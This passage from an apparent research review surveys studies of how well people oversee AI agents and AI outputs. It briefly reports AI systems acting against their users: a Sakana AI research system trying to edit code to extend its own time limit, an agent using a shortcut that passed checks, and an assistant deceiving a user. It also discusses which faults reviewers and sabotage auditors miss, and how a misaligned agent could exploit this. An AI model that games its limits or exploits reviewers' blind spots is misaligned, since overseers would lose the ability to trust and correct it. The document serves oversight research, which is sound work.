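A company could judge its reviewers by asking how careful they were, by watching what they do, or by testing whether they catch faults. Dissanayake and colleagues measured all three:

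- *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work. Participants rated their confidence and their thoroughness from 1 to 5.
- *Behavioural oversight* is what people visibly do to find or evaluate evidence beyond the agent's initial output, such as reading the code, rereading the requirements or running tests.
- *Effective oversight* is whether they identify the planted fault and fix it.

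Participants' confidence was almost useless as a guide to their effectiveness. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix a silent fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the fault and 4.12 when they had not. Seeing their results barely changed this, even though some had just learned that a solution they trusted was wrong.

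Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants fixed one silent fault and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the fault. Participants who generally rated themselves high were not reliably more thorough than those who rated themselves low. Participants gave these ratings after finishing, so finding a fault may have made them feel more thorough.

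Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but the 10.8 minutes include the time it took to repair the fault. Participants also spent longer on the timetable task, which they nearly always got wrong (8.7 minutes), than on the refund task, which they usually got right (6.1 minutes). In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied students using a code completion tool with built-in attention checks. They found that longer dwell times were associated with better performance on the checks, and accepting more suggestions with worse performance. Neither study randomly assigned people to work slowly or quickly, so neither shows that slowing reviewers down would help.

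Keystroke rates and cursor movements also did not distinguish successful reviews from failed ones. Eye tracking and heart measurements were not reliable indicators of success either. Participants spent more of their time not typing in successful reviews (62%, compared with 43% in failed ones), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer that counted reviewers' clicks and keystrokes could easily mistake careful reading for idleness.

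### Where the reviews failed

In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent fault, participants did more to check the agent's work than run the mandatory checks. To find out why so many reviews still failed, Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each one got.

| How the review ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the mandatory checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks | 23 |
| Looked for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 |
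| Produced evidence of the fault but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault after checks aimed at the task's requirements | 26 |
| Fixed the fault in some other way | 2 |

Generic checks could include rerunning the example that came with the task, or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. Either could miss the fault in the refund task. Even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would miss it, because the function handled cancellations correctly.

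Participants usually fixed the fault once they had evidence of it. They produced this evidence in 35 tasks, recognised the fault in 30 of those, and fixed it in 26 of those 30 (87%). The weakest step was working out what to test. In the chain of reach, fidelity, detection and action, most of the loss was in detection, and action was fairly strong.

The second round supports this explanation. Participants went beyond the mandatory checks in almost the same share of tasks as before (92% and 91%), but they recognised the fault in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. They seem to have chosen their checks better and interpreted the results better. If so, telling engineers to check everything may achieve less than helping them see which requirements nobody has tested.

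One participant did this unprompted, noticing that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters. The participant tried it, and the code failed. Another assumed that the solution was correct because it had passed the test cases and the mandatory checks. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found the same shortcut outside the laboratory, where developers who use software agents sometimes treat test results as a guarantee that the code is correct.

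### Alertness after a visible failure

Overall, a visible failure did not make people more careful afterwards, although Dissanayake and colleagues had expected it to. Participants fixed close to 40% of silent faults whether these came before or after the visible failure in the same round. The timing may have mattered, though. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after the visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

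One interpretation is that a failure makes people alert and a single success restores their trust. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, so a couple of weaker programmers could account for much of the difference. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

Fading alertness alone also doesn't explain the fall to 9%, because it should only have returned participants to the rate they achieved before the visible failure, about 39%. Either a success after a failure makes people unusually trusting, or the figure was low by chance. A larger study could test this by varying the number of correct tasks in between. The answer matters because an engineer whose agents rarely misbehave may see hundreds of sound changes between faults.

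### Better displays of what the agent did

Programmers can run an agent's code to see whether it works, but when an agent has searched the web for an answer, the reviewer may have little to go on except a *trace*, the record of the agent's steps and reasoning. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether people find more errors when the trace is presented better. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent had made the errors itself.

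In the first study, participants used an existing display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. They found it wordy and missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In the most common error, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Six participants encountered this error. Three of them noticed it, but none of those three reached the correct answer.

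The second study tried out three summaries of the trace:

- a *flowchart* of the agent's main steps
- a *citation* summary, which justifies the answer in prose and links phrases to screenshots
- a *specification*, which lists the requirements the answer has to meet and the assumptions the agent made

Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citation summary and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with its own set of questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. But participants' comments suggest that flowcharts carry a risk, because people who approved a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a reasonable plan and still misread a price, and a summary of the plan will not show that error.

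In the third study, the researchers built the specification into the existing display and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are derived from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| | Existing display | New display |
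|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when approving a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught as many wrong answers with either display, and the new display's slight gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. They caught errors faster with the new display but were also more confident about the wrong answers they approved. With so few participants, all these effects are uncertain. The 95% interval for the effect on accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94 standard deviations, so the new display could have moderately reduced accuracy or greatly improved it.

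The new display's design may explain the pattern. It saved participants time by taking them straight to the relevant part of the trace, but it gave them little evidence that did not come from the agent. The researchers wrote the list of requirements by hand and filled it in from the trace, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. Participants also tended to check the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

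Accuracy may also have been similar because participants could search the web with either display, and many redid the task themselves. Redoing the task is a good way to get independent evidence, but several participants said they would not go to that trouble in everyday life. If so, people would probably catch fewer errors at work than in the study, whichever display they used.

### What planted faults can measure

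A company's records normally show which faults its engineers caught, but not how many they missed. Researchers can count the missed faults if they plant the faults themselves. They can also show the same faults to many people and identify the step where each failed review went wrong.

A detection rate is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate, and studies don't always report one. *Looks Fine to Me* included 72 tasks with correct code but doesn't report how often participants objected to that code or broke it. Participants had to fix the actual fault, so random suspicion could not have produced the better results in the second round. But their extra caution may have harmed their work on the tasks with correct code in ways the results do not show.

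Two experiments show why detection rates should be read alongside false alarm rates. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, short statements of what must be true of a program's result. The programmers recognised 49% of the incorrect assertions and wrongly rejected 26% of the correct ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that evaluates teaching videos, experts caught 44% of planted errors with a false alarm rate of 10%. The programmers' detection rate was slightly higher, but d′, which measures how well people tell faulty items from sound ones, is about 0.6 for the programmers and 1.1 for the video experts. The tasks were too different to conclude that one group was more skilled, but the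 video experts' objections were clearly more informative.

The choice of faults matters at least as much as the choice of measure. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of planted errors when the AI system's rating was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three and 55% when it was off by four. Detection rates also ranged from 8% to 75% across programming tasks. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also describes the faults, and a company that wanted a reassuring result could raise the rate by planting obvious errors.

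Planted faults may also differ in kind from the ones that AI systems produce. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students who used an AI model to write code. Some of the code was wrong because of how the student had worded the request. When the code was correct, the researchers' software usually inserted a small bug before the student saw it. Students more often edited the code directly to fix an inserted bug, and more often reworded their request when it had caused the fault. Their next attempt was more likely to succeed when the bug had been inserted. The students could see that tests had failed in both cases, so the experiment measured repair, not detection. Still, the results suggest that a small bug in an otherwise correct program may be easier to fix than a program that solves the wrong problem. Kaufman and colleagues avoided this difficulty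 by using incorrect assertions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written, though those models are now several generations old.

### Rare faults, ordinary work and systems that adapt

Faults were common in all of these experiments. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a third of the tasks had a silent fault and another third had a visible failure. In the third display study, half of the answers were wrong. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1% of those images, and they missed a smaller share as cancerous cells became more common. Taking a majority vote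 among seven students slightly raised the miss rate, because a majority usually repeats a mistake that most people make.

Sorting images of cells is different from reading code, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But misaligned changes may be far rarer than one in ten, since an engineer may review hundreds of sound changes for each misaligned one. Planted-fault experiments therefore probably overstate how often an engineer would notice a misaligned change, and a trial's designers have to choose the number of planted faults carefully.

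The laboratory also differs from ordinary work in ways that could either improve or worsen reviewers' performance. The 36 programmers wore glasses that recorded where they looked, and they had no queue of other changes and no manager waiting for a release, which would tend to make them more careful. But they were working on unfamiliar code, and nothing depended on the outcome. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and so did not seem worth as much effort. The 39% therefore doesn't establish an upper or a lower limit on what engineers achieve at work.

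An experiment that starts with finished, faulty work also misses any effect that oversight has earlier. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising agents on live websites, with 48 participants. The strategy more reliably affected how many problematic actions participants encountered than whether they corrected the ones they saw. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, a benefit that a planted-fault experiment would not detect.

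The planted errors in these studies were also not attempts to deceive anyone. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 25 auditors could detect sabotage in research projects. The auditors were told that each project had a 50% chance of being sabotaged, and they barely separated sabotaged from honest work. Their AUROC was 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

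A misaligned agent might also adapt to its reviewers, whereas planted faults don't change. The average of 39% in *Looks Fine to Me* gives roughly equal weight to all six faults, but an agent that had learned what reviewers overlook would favour faults like the one in the timetable, which only 1 participant in 12 fixed.

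## Experiments that change what reviewers see, know or do

Planted faults show how much reviewers miss, but a company also needs to know what would help them miss less. Researchers test this by changing one component of review, such as the information on the screen or the order of the steps, and comparing the results. In five such studies from 2024 to 2026, several changes that sounded sensible did not help or did harm.

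### AI assistance for human raters

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI assistance helps people make the kinds of judgements needed to oversee AI. They recruited 416 people online and collected 35,613 judgements from them on 3,957 items from eight datasets. In one dataset, raters decided whether an AI model's final message was deceptive, and in another, whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe task. The rest covered suspicious behaviour by AI agents, factual and cultural questions, reasoning puzzles, bias, and which of two AI replies a user had preferred. Every item had a reference answer.

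Three people judged each item in each of three conditions, and the most common answer counted as the committee's answer:

- *Unassisted* raters saw only the item.
- *Top-N* raters also saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short rationale. The order was random and the model's confidence was hidden, so that raters would not simply pick its favourite.
- *Subtask* raters worked through smaller questions that Gemini 3 Flash had derived from the item. The model filled in the answers it was confident about and left the others to the rater.

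Both models also answered every item on their own. Shi and colleagues could therefore look separately at the items that each model got wrong.

| Items | Committee accuracy, unassisted | Committee accuracy, assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Top-N: all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Top-N: items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtasks: all items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Subtasks: items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

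Overall accuracy hardly changed, but assisted committees gave roughly 40% fewer correct answers on the items that the model got wrong. A human reviewer matters most on those items, because agreeing with a correct model does not change the outcome.

Top-N assistance showed raters alternatives to the model's leading candidate, but raters seldom used them to correct a wrong answer. When the leading candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception dataset and 16% on the dataset of user preferences. In one conversation, an AI assistant gave an answer that presumed the user was male, then told the user it had no information about their gender. All three unassisted raters recognised the deception. With Top-N assistance, the leading candidate described the message as truthful, and two of three raters agreed.

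Subtask delegation was supposed to direct people's effort to the parts where the model had low confidence. But on the cultural questions, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. Raters mostly checked the model's answers, so the study provides little evidence on whether giving people only the hard parts helps with those questions. In a process evaluation, this would count as a failure to deliver the intervention.

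Splitting a question into subtasks can also do harm. One item asked for a Danish film director whose birth year was related in a specified way to those of two other people. Gemini's final answer was correct, but raters saw only its subtasks. Each of the three subtasks started from a different fact that the model had filled in, and each ended with a different wrong director. Shi and colleagues also cite earlier work by Xu and colleagues, in which using subtasks failed completely at detecting deception. The smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

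### How an average can hide lost corrections

Shi and colleagues' notation makes it easier to see why overall accuracy barely moved. Let A = 1 if the model answers an item correctly and A = 0 if it does not, and let H do the same for the human committee. Two quantities describe how the committee performs:

- q₀ = Pr(H = 1 | A = 0), its accuracy on items the model gets wrong
- q₁ = Pr(H = 1 | A = 1), its accuracy on items the model gets right

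Its overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by how often the model is wrong or right:

**Pr(H = 1) = Pr(A = 0) × q₀ + Pr(A = 1) × q₁**

Assistance can therefore lower q₀ and raise q₁ while the total stays about the same. With Top-N assistance, q₀ fell by 16.1 percentage points and q₁ rose by 7.3. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items, which gives the following numbers of correct committee answers per 1,000 items.

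| | Unassisted | Top-N |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right (653 items) | 498 | 546 |
| Sonnet wrong (347 items) | 127 | 71 |
| Total | 625 | 617 |

Committees corrected 56 fewer errors and avoided 48 mistakes of their own, so the total fell by only 8.

Overall accuracy becomes more misleading as models improve. If Top-N assistance always changed q₀ and q₁ by these amounts, it would raise overall accuracy whenever the model was right on more than about 69% of items. If the model was right on 99% of items, overall accuracy would rise by 7 points even though people would correct far fewer of the model's errors. A company whose agents rarely misbehave would be in this position, and if it reported overall accuracy, the assistance would look like a success.

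Assisted raters departed from the model less often both when it was wrong and when it was right. They could have become less willing to object without getting worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. d′ can help separate these two effects if every departure from a correct model answer counts as a false alarm. Calculated this way, d′ rose from about 0.41 to 0.45 with subtasks and fell from about 0.38 to 0.16 with Top-N. Subtasks seem mainly to have made raters more willing to agree, while Top-N also seems to have made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is only a rough guide, since d′ suits yes-or-no judgements and many items had more than two possible answers.

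### Choosing between the human and the model

Shi and colleagues also measured how much an organisation could gain by using the committee's answer on some items and the model's on others. They call Ω = Pr(H = 1, A = 0) the *opportunity*, the share of items on which the committee would correct the model. They call R = Pr(H = 0, A = 1) the *risk*, the share on which the committee would replace a right answer with a wrong one. For Sonnet and unassisted committees, Ω was 12.7% and R was 15.5%. A perfect chooser would be right whenever either source was:

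**Pr(A = 1) + Ω = 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%**

Its gain over the better single source is the smaller of Ω and R, here 12.7 points. Two sources that make the same mistakes would offer no gain. With Top-N assistance, Ω fell to about 7%, which lowers the ceiling to about 72%.

Some of the unassisted committees' corrections were clearly relevant to safety. Among the household tasks with specific objects and actions, committees correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that committees accepted. On seven of the eight datasets, unassisted committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although they were less accurate overall than either model. The two models' errors were also more correlated with each other (0.60) than with the committees' errors (0.41).

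Nobody has a rule that always chooses the better source, though. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, source and confidence measure, and even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better source alone. Many of the rules relied on how confident or consistent the model was, which fails when the model is confidently wrong. On the three datasets about deception, sabotage and unsafe tasks, one rule based on the model's consistency and two based on the content of the question jointly missed about 59% of the useful human corrections, compared with only 3% or 4% on the other five datasets. A company that sends engineers only the work its agents are uncertain about may therefore save time, but the engineers would never see the confident errors.

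### Gains and losses by dataset

Overall accuracy changed little, but the effects of assistance also differed widely between datasets. Both kinds of assistance raised accuracy by more than 30 points on the bias dataset. Top-N lowered it by 26.3 points on the factual questions and by 6.2 points on the deception dataset. When the household robot's plan was detailed and unsafe, committees were right 89.7% of the time without assistance, 81.2% with Top-N and 84.9% with subtasks. Assistance improved their accuracy on safe plans.

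Much of the spread would make sense if assistance simply pulled people toward the model's answer. On the held-out bias items, Sonnet scored 84.5% alone and unassisted committees 37.9%, so people gained by following it. On the held-out factual questions, unassisted committees scored 80.4%. The assistants had no web search, and most raters weren't told not to look things up. The loss on these questions may therefore reflect advice from a poorly equipped assistant to people who could have found the answer themselves.

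Shi and colleagues caution that none of these comparisons identifies a causal effect of assistance. They ran the conditions as separate studies and cannot confirm from their records that they assigned participants at random. They also tested each kind of assistance with only one model, so they cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the model. The gain on the bias dataset is especially uncertain because it comes from 120 items and, in the unassisted condition, 13 people.

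Raters made fewer corrections with either kind of assistance, but the agreement between these two results is weaker evidence than it seems because both comparisons use the same unassisted raters. If those raters had simply been more able, they should also have done better on the items the model got right, but they did worse. Some other difference between the groups could still have contributed.

Shi and colleagues also describe two mistakes in their data that could have reversed their conclusions. On the factual questions, the unassisted committees had about seven answers per question because of old records, while the assisted ones had about three. Larger committees vote more accurately, so unassisted people looked better than they were. On the cultural questions, the software discarded 25.8% of unassisted answers because of their format, but only 0.08% of answers in the subtask condition.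 This accounted for most of the apparent advantage of subtasks on those questions. The researchers corrected both problems, but anyone who compares two kinds of review could make the same mistakes.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If seeing the AI's answer makes people depart from it less, an obvious remedy is to have them make their own judgement before they see it. Psychologists call this a form of *cognitive forcing*, because it makes people think the problem through before they can lean on advice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised trial with 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students.

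Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from what they believed was an AI system that had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, the researchers had set the recommendations by hand to get steadily worse. The recommendations were correct for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the picture of the heartbeat also came from a different recording than the sound, which gave participants another sign that something was wrong.

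Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they listened. The other half listened, answered, saw the recommendation and could then change their answer. Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. Participants resisted the system to some extent, since anyone who always followed it would have scored zero in the last block. But in each of the last three blocks, assisted accuracy was lower than the accuracy of the second group's initial answers. The accuracy of those initial answers did not change significantly over the session, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation for the decline.

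Judging first did not help overall. In the last block, the judge-first group scored 52.08% and the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 64.58%. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The averages and spreads they report imply a 95% interval for this gap from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. Any benefit in the last block was therefore probably small, but the result does not firmly establish that judging first does harm.

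The participants who judged first did form an independent view, as the procedure intended. The problem arose afterwards, when they could give it up. Their confidence before seeing the advice fell over the session, but their accuracy at that point did not. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the system. Only 6 of the 48 reported afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

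An organisation could respond by protecting the reviewer's first judgement, for example by sending every disagreement between that judgement and the AI to a second reviewer instead of letting the first reviewer change her mind. This would preserve the corrections that Ω measures but would leave more disagreements to resolve. The trial did not test it. The organisation could also give reviewers evidence without a verdict. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Jain and colleagues in which raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the model's conclusion.

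The trial's setting was also unusual, because participants had little information about the patient and the system failed by being wrong every time. Because reliability always fell in the same order, the trial does not show how doctors would respond to a system that failed suddenly or only occasionally. It also cannot separate the effect of the wrong recommendations in the last block from that of the mismatched pictures.

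### The same mistake with a different label

People might defer to an AI system because of what it says or because of what they believe about AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, isolated the effect of belief. They asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to reconsider a mark of 5 out of 10 for a piece of student work. The mark was always wrong, and they randomly attributed it to a human colleague or an AI grader.

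They also randomly varied the direction of the error by changing the student's work. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct and the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, one answer was correct and the fair mark was 2. Teachers saw which answers were correct, so they could easily work out the fair mark. The outcome was the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off in either version.

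| Error | Average distance, "human" label | Average distance, "AI" label | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Mark too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they believed that an AI system had given them. The adjusted effect is 22% of the average distance under the human label. The label had no detectable effect on how teachers corrected lenient marks, but the interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, Goulas and colleagues report that the two effects differed significantly when they analysed all the teachers together.

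The researchers suggest that teachers deferred to harsh AI marks because harshness made the AI grader seem competent, and they estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect. This explanation is doubtful. Teachers rated the human colleague's ability higher than the AI grader's in both versions, so it is unclear why perceived ability would lead them to defer to the AI. They also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, and may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to fit that choice.

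The experiment is still useful for studying review because the work and the proposed mark were identical under both labels, so differences in the AI system's accuracy or writing style cannot explain the result. The average effect was modest, at 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, and each teacher marked one exercise, with no consequences for a real student. Because the fair mark was so easy to work out, the experiment mostly measured teachers' willingness to correct an error rather than their ability to find one.

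### Recommendations that discriminate

Reviewers' own preferences may also conflict with the purpose of the review. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, studied this at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany to choose between two applicants for a job or loan, twelve times each.

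The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier done a timed addition task and played a game that measured whether they would repay money. The researchers trained AI models to predict how well each applicant had done. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The "generic" models used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans more weakly. The researchers randomly assigned professionals to no AI, a fair model or a generic model, and told those with a generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

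Professionals without AI favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. Professionals using the generic model favoured men instead, and their choices also disadvantaged Italians. Human oversight therefore did not prevent the generic model from introducing discrimination against women.

Even when a model gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, these reviewers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. Yet the generic model still shifted the overall pattern of choices in its direction, and reviewers overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences. A company could therefore be wrong to take such frequent disagreement as proof of independent oversight.

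The payment scheme may have contributed. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose had performed well, and most would have earned more by always following either model. They were not rewarded for avoiding discrimination. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, interviewees described their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Their position resembles that of the personnel manager with two conflicting duties in Sterz and colleagues' account of fitting intentions. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

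The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) draws on the experiment to recommend training, continuous monitoring of outcomes, guidelines on overriding AI, and giving decision-makers data about their own performance and possible biases. The experiment tested none of these measures. The last has some support from the experiment by Walter, Biermann and Horton, in which feedback on past decisions helped.

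### The effort of making a correction

The remaining study, *Bias in the Loop* (2025), had 2,784 participants check values that an AI system had extracted from tables in companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. They could accept each value or flag it as incorrect. The study varied whether the system's early suggestions were all correct or all wrong, whether a correction took extra effort, and whether participants could earn more by performing well.

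Participants corrected the system less often when doing so took more work, and the incentives had no effect on performance. Attitudes toward AI predicted success better than demographic characteristics did, but the researchers only measured those attitudes, so changing them might not change performance.

The effect of effort supports Sterz and colleagues' concern about requiring reviewers to file a report only when they override the AI, though the task was probably much simpler than reading code. An approval screen could cause the same problem if an engineer can accept a change with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it.

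### Comparing the components

The five studies changed different parts of review and expected different mechanisms to follow.

| Study | Component changed | Expected mechanism | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, Top-N | Candidate answers with reasons | Alternatives help people recognise a wrong answer | Online raters, eight datasets | Fewer of the model's errors corrected |
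| Shi and colleagues, subtasks | Question split into parts | People concentrate on what the model is unsure of | Online raters, eight datasets | Slightly higher overall accuracy, fewer of the model's errors corrected |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Judgement before or after the AI's answer | An independent view protects against bad advice | Physicians and students, heart sounds | No overall benefit from judging first |
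| Goulas and colleagues | "AI" or "human" label | Beliefs about the source affect willingness to correct | Teachers, one exercise each | Harsh marks corrected less under the AI label |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | No AI, fair AI or discriminatory AI | People override discriminatory advice | Hiring and lending professionals | Choices shifted toward the model's bias |
| *Bias in the Loop* | Effort of correcting, incentives, early accuracy | Lower costs or higher rewards make people check more carefully | Checking extracted data | Extra effort reduced corrections, incentives had no effect |

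The studies differ in their participants, tasks, AI systems and measures of success all at once, so their varied results do not establish that the effect of review depends on context. Judging first might have failed because the participants were physicians, because heart sounds are hard to classify or because the researchers had advertised the system as 96% accurate. Comparing these physicians with teachers who marked a single exercise cannot show which of these was the reason.

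Comparisons within a study are more informative. They suggest that people move part of the way toward the AI's answer, which helps when the AI is better at the task than they are and hurts when it is worse. This fits the opposite results on Shi and colleagues' bias and factual datasets. It also fits the heart-sound trial, where the same people in the same room did worse as the recommendations got worse, and the hiring and lending experiment, where choices shifted in the same direction as the model's output.

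How good the AI was compared with the person seems to have mattered most, and that depends on the model and the task as much as on the workplace. These results therefore give some support to the objection that a model's properties may matter more than the setting in which people review its work. A realist evaluator could still fairly describe the results as one mechanism with different outcomes in different contexts.

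The five studies cannot settle the matter, because the researchers hardly varied working conditions. *Bias in the Loop* changed effort and incentives, but none of the studies assigned people to heavy or light workloads or gave some reviewers more authority than others. Two did examine experience. Schlicker and colleagues found that it did not affect their results, and Goulas and colleagues found that the label's effect did not vary significantly with teaching experience. Participants also mostly worked alone, whereas reviewers in a company talk to one another and may pick up each other's habits. To learn whether judging first helps unhurried engineers more than hurried ones, researchers would have to vary both the time and the procedure while keeping the agent and its faults the same.

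## How review is carried out in working organisations

Participants in an experiment know their job is to judge the item in front of them. At work, people also decide which items to review, often with other tasks waiting. Researchers who observed or surveyed people working with AI agents in 2025 and 2026 found that much of what agents do gets little scrutiny, even from people who say they read the agents' code carefully. Without planting faults, researchers can seldom measure a detection rate through observation, but they can see which parts of review people carry out and what they do in place of the parts they skip.

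### Checking agents' work in a biology laboratory

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory for the research institute Data & Society. They followed a team of biologists and computer scientists who test whether coding agents can do ordinary laboratory tasks in a way that scientists would accept. The published cases come from notes on meetings with the team between October and December 2025. The team writes repeatable tasks, runs the agents on them, and examines the outputs, logs and failures afterwards instead of watching the agents continuously.

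Passi and Singh use the cases to illustrate three oversight practices:

- *Post-hoc auditing* means reconstructing what an agent did after it has finished.
- *Real-time monitoring* means following the agent while it works, and approving, correcting or stopping its steps.
- *Steering* means setting the agent's task, limits and permissions before it starts.

The auditing case shows why checking the result may not be enough. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated each fly's average speed and then averaged across flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed the agent's method. The lead researcher called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong".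 An experiment that scored reviewers against the correct number would have counted an objection to this answer as a false alarm.

It is hard to tell whether such a shortcut is an honest error. Passi and Singh also cite a clearer case of an agent working against its user's wishes. The company Sakana AI was testing a system that automates research. When experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

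The monitoring case involves only a plot that a researcher uses to check an analysis of a walking fly's leg movements. The fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the two lines on the plot don't, there is an error earlier in the analysis. The check takes seconds but misses some faults. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one. An agent that moves data between them without allowing for this can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot will still look plausible.

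The steering case was a debate over how much of the scientific method to put in the agent's instructions. The project's supervisor worried that detailed instructions would "smuggle a solution" into the test. Detailed instructions also take an expert's time to write, and a user who spells out every step has already done much of the work. But with sparse instructions, the agent had to make more assumptions, and it did slightly worse in one small experiment.

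Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires four things:

- *knowledge* of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail
- *observation* of its actions and intermediate steps, as well as its output
- *control* over its permissions and direction
- *intervention* in time to stop or repair a failure

Builders of the observed systems had put most of their effort into intervention, such as confirmation prompts, and less into knowledge and observation. This is partly because a prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. In one cited study, a system of five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Checking how the agents got their answer would have meant reading a log about as long as a research paper.

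These four requirements overlap with the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues. Knowledge and observation correspond roughly to epistemic access, and control and intervention to causal power. But none of them corresponds to self-control or fitting intentions, so a reviewer could meet all four and still skim. Passi and Singh partly address this by recommending that employers give overseers time, training and authority.

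The fieldwork covers one team, and the cases come largely from meetings with two of its members. The team's job was to find faults in agents, so it was probably more careful than people who use agents for other work. Passi and Singh do not count how often each kind of failure occurred. Their cases are most useful for identifying faults that an experimenter might not think to plant, such as a correct answer reached by an unacceptable method.

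### Reviewing code and approving actions

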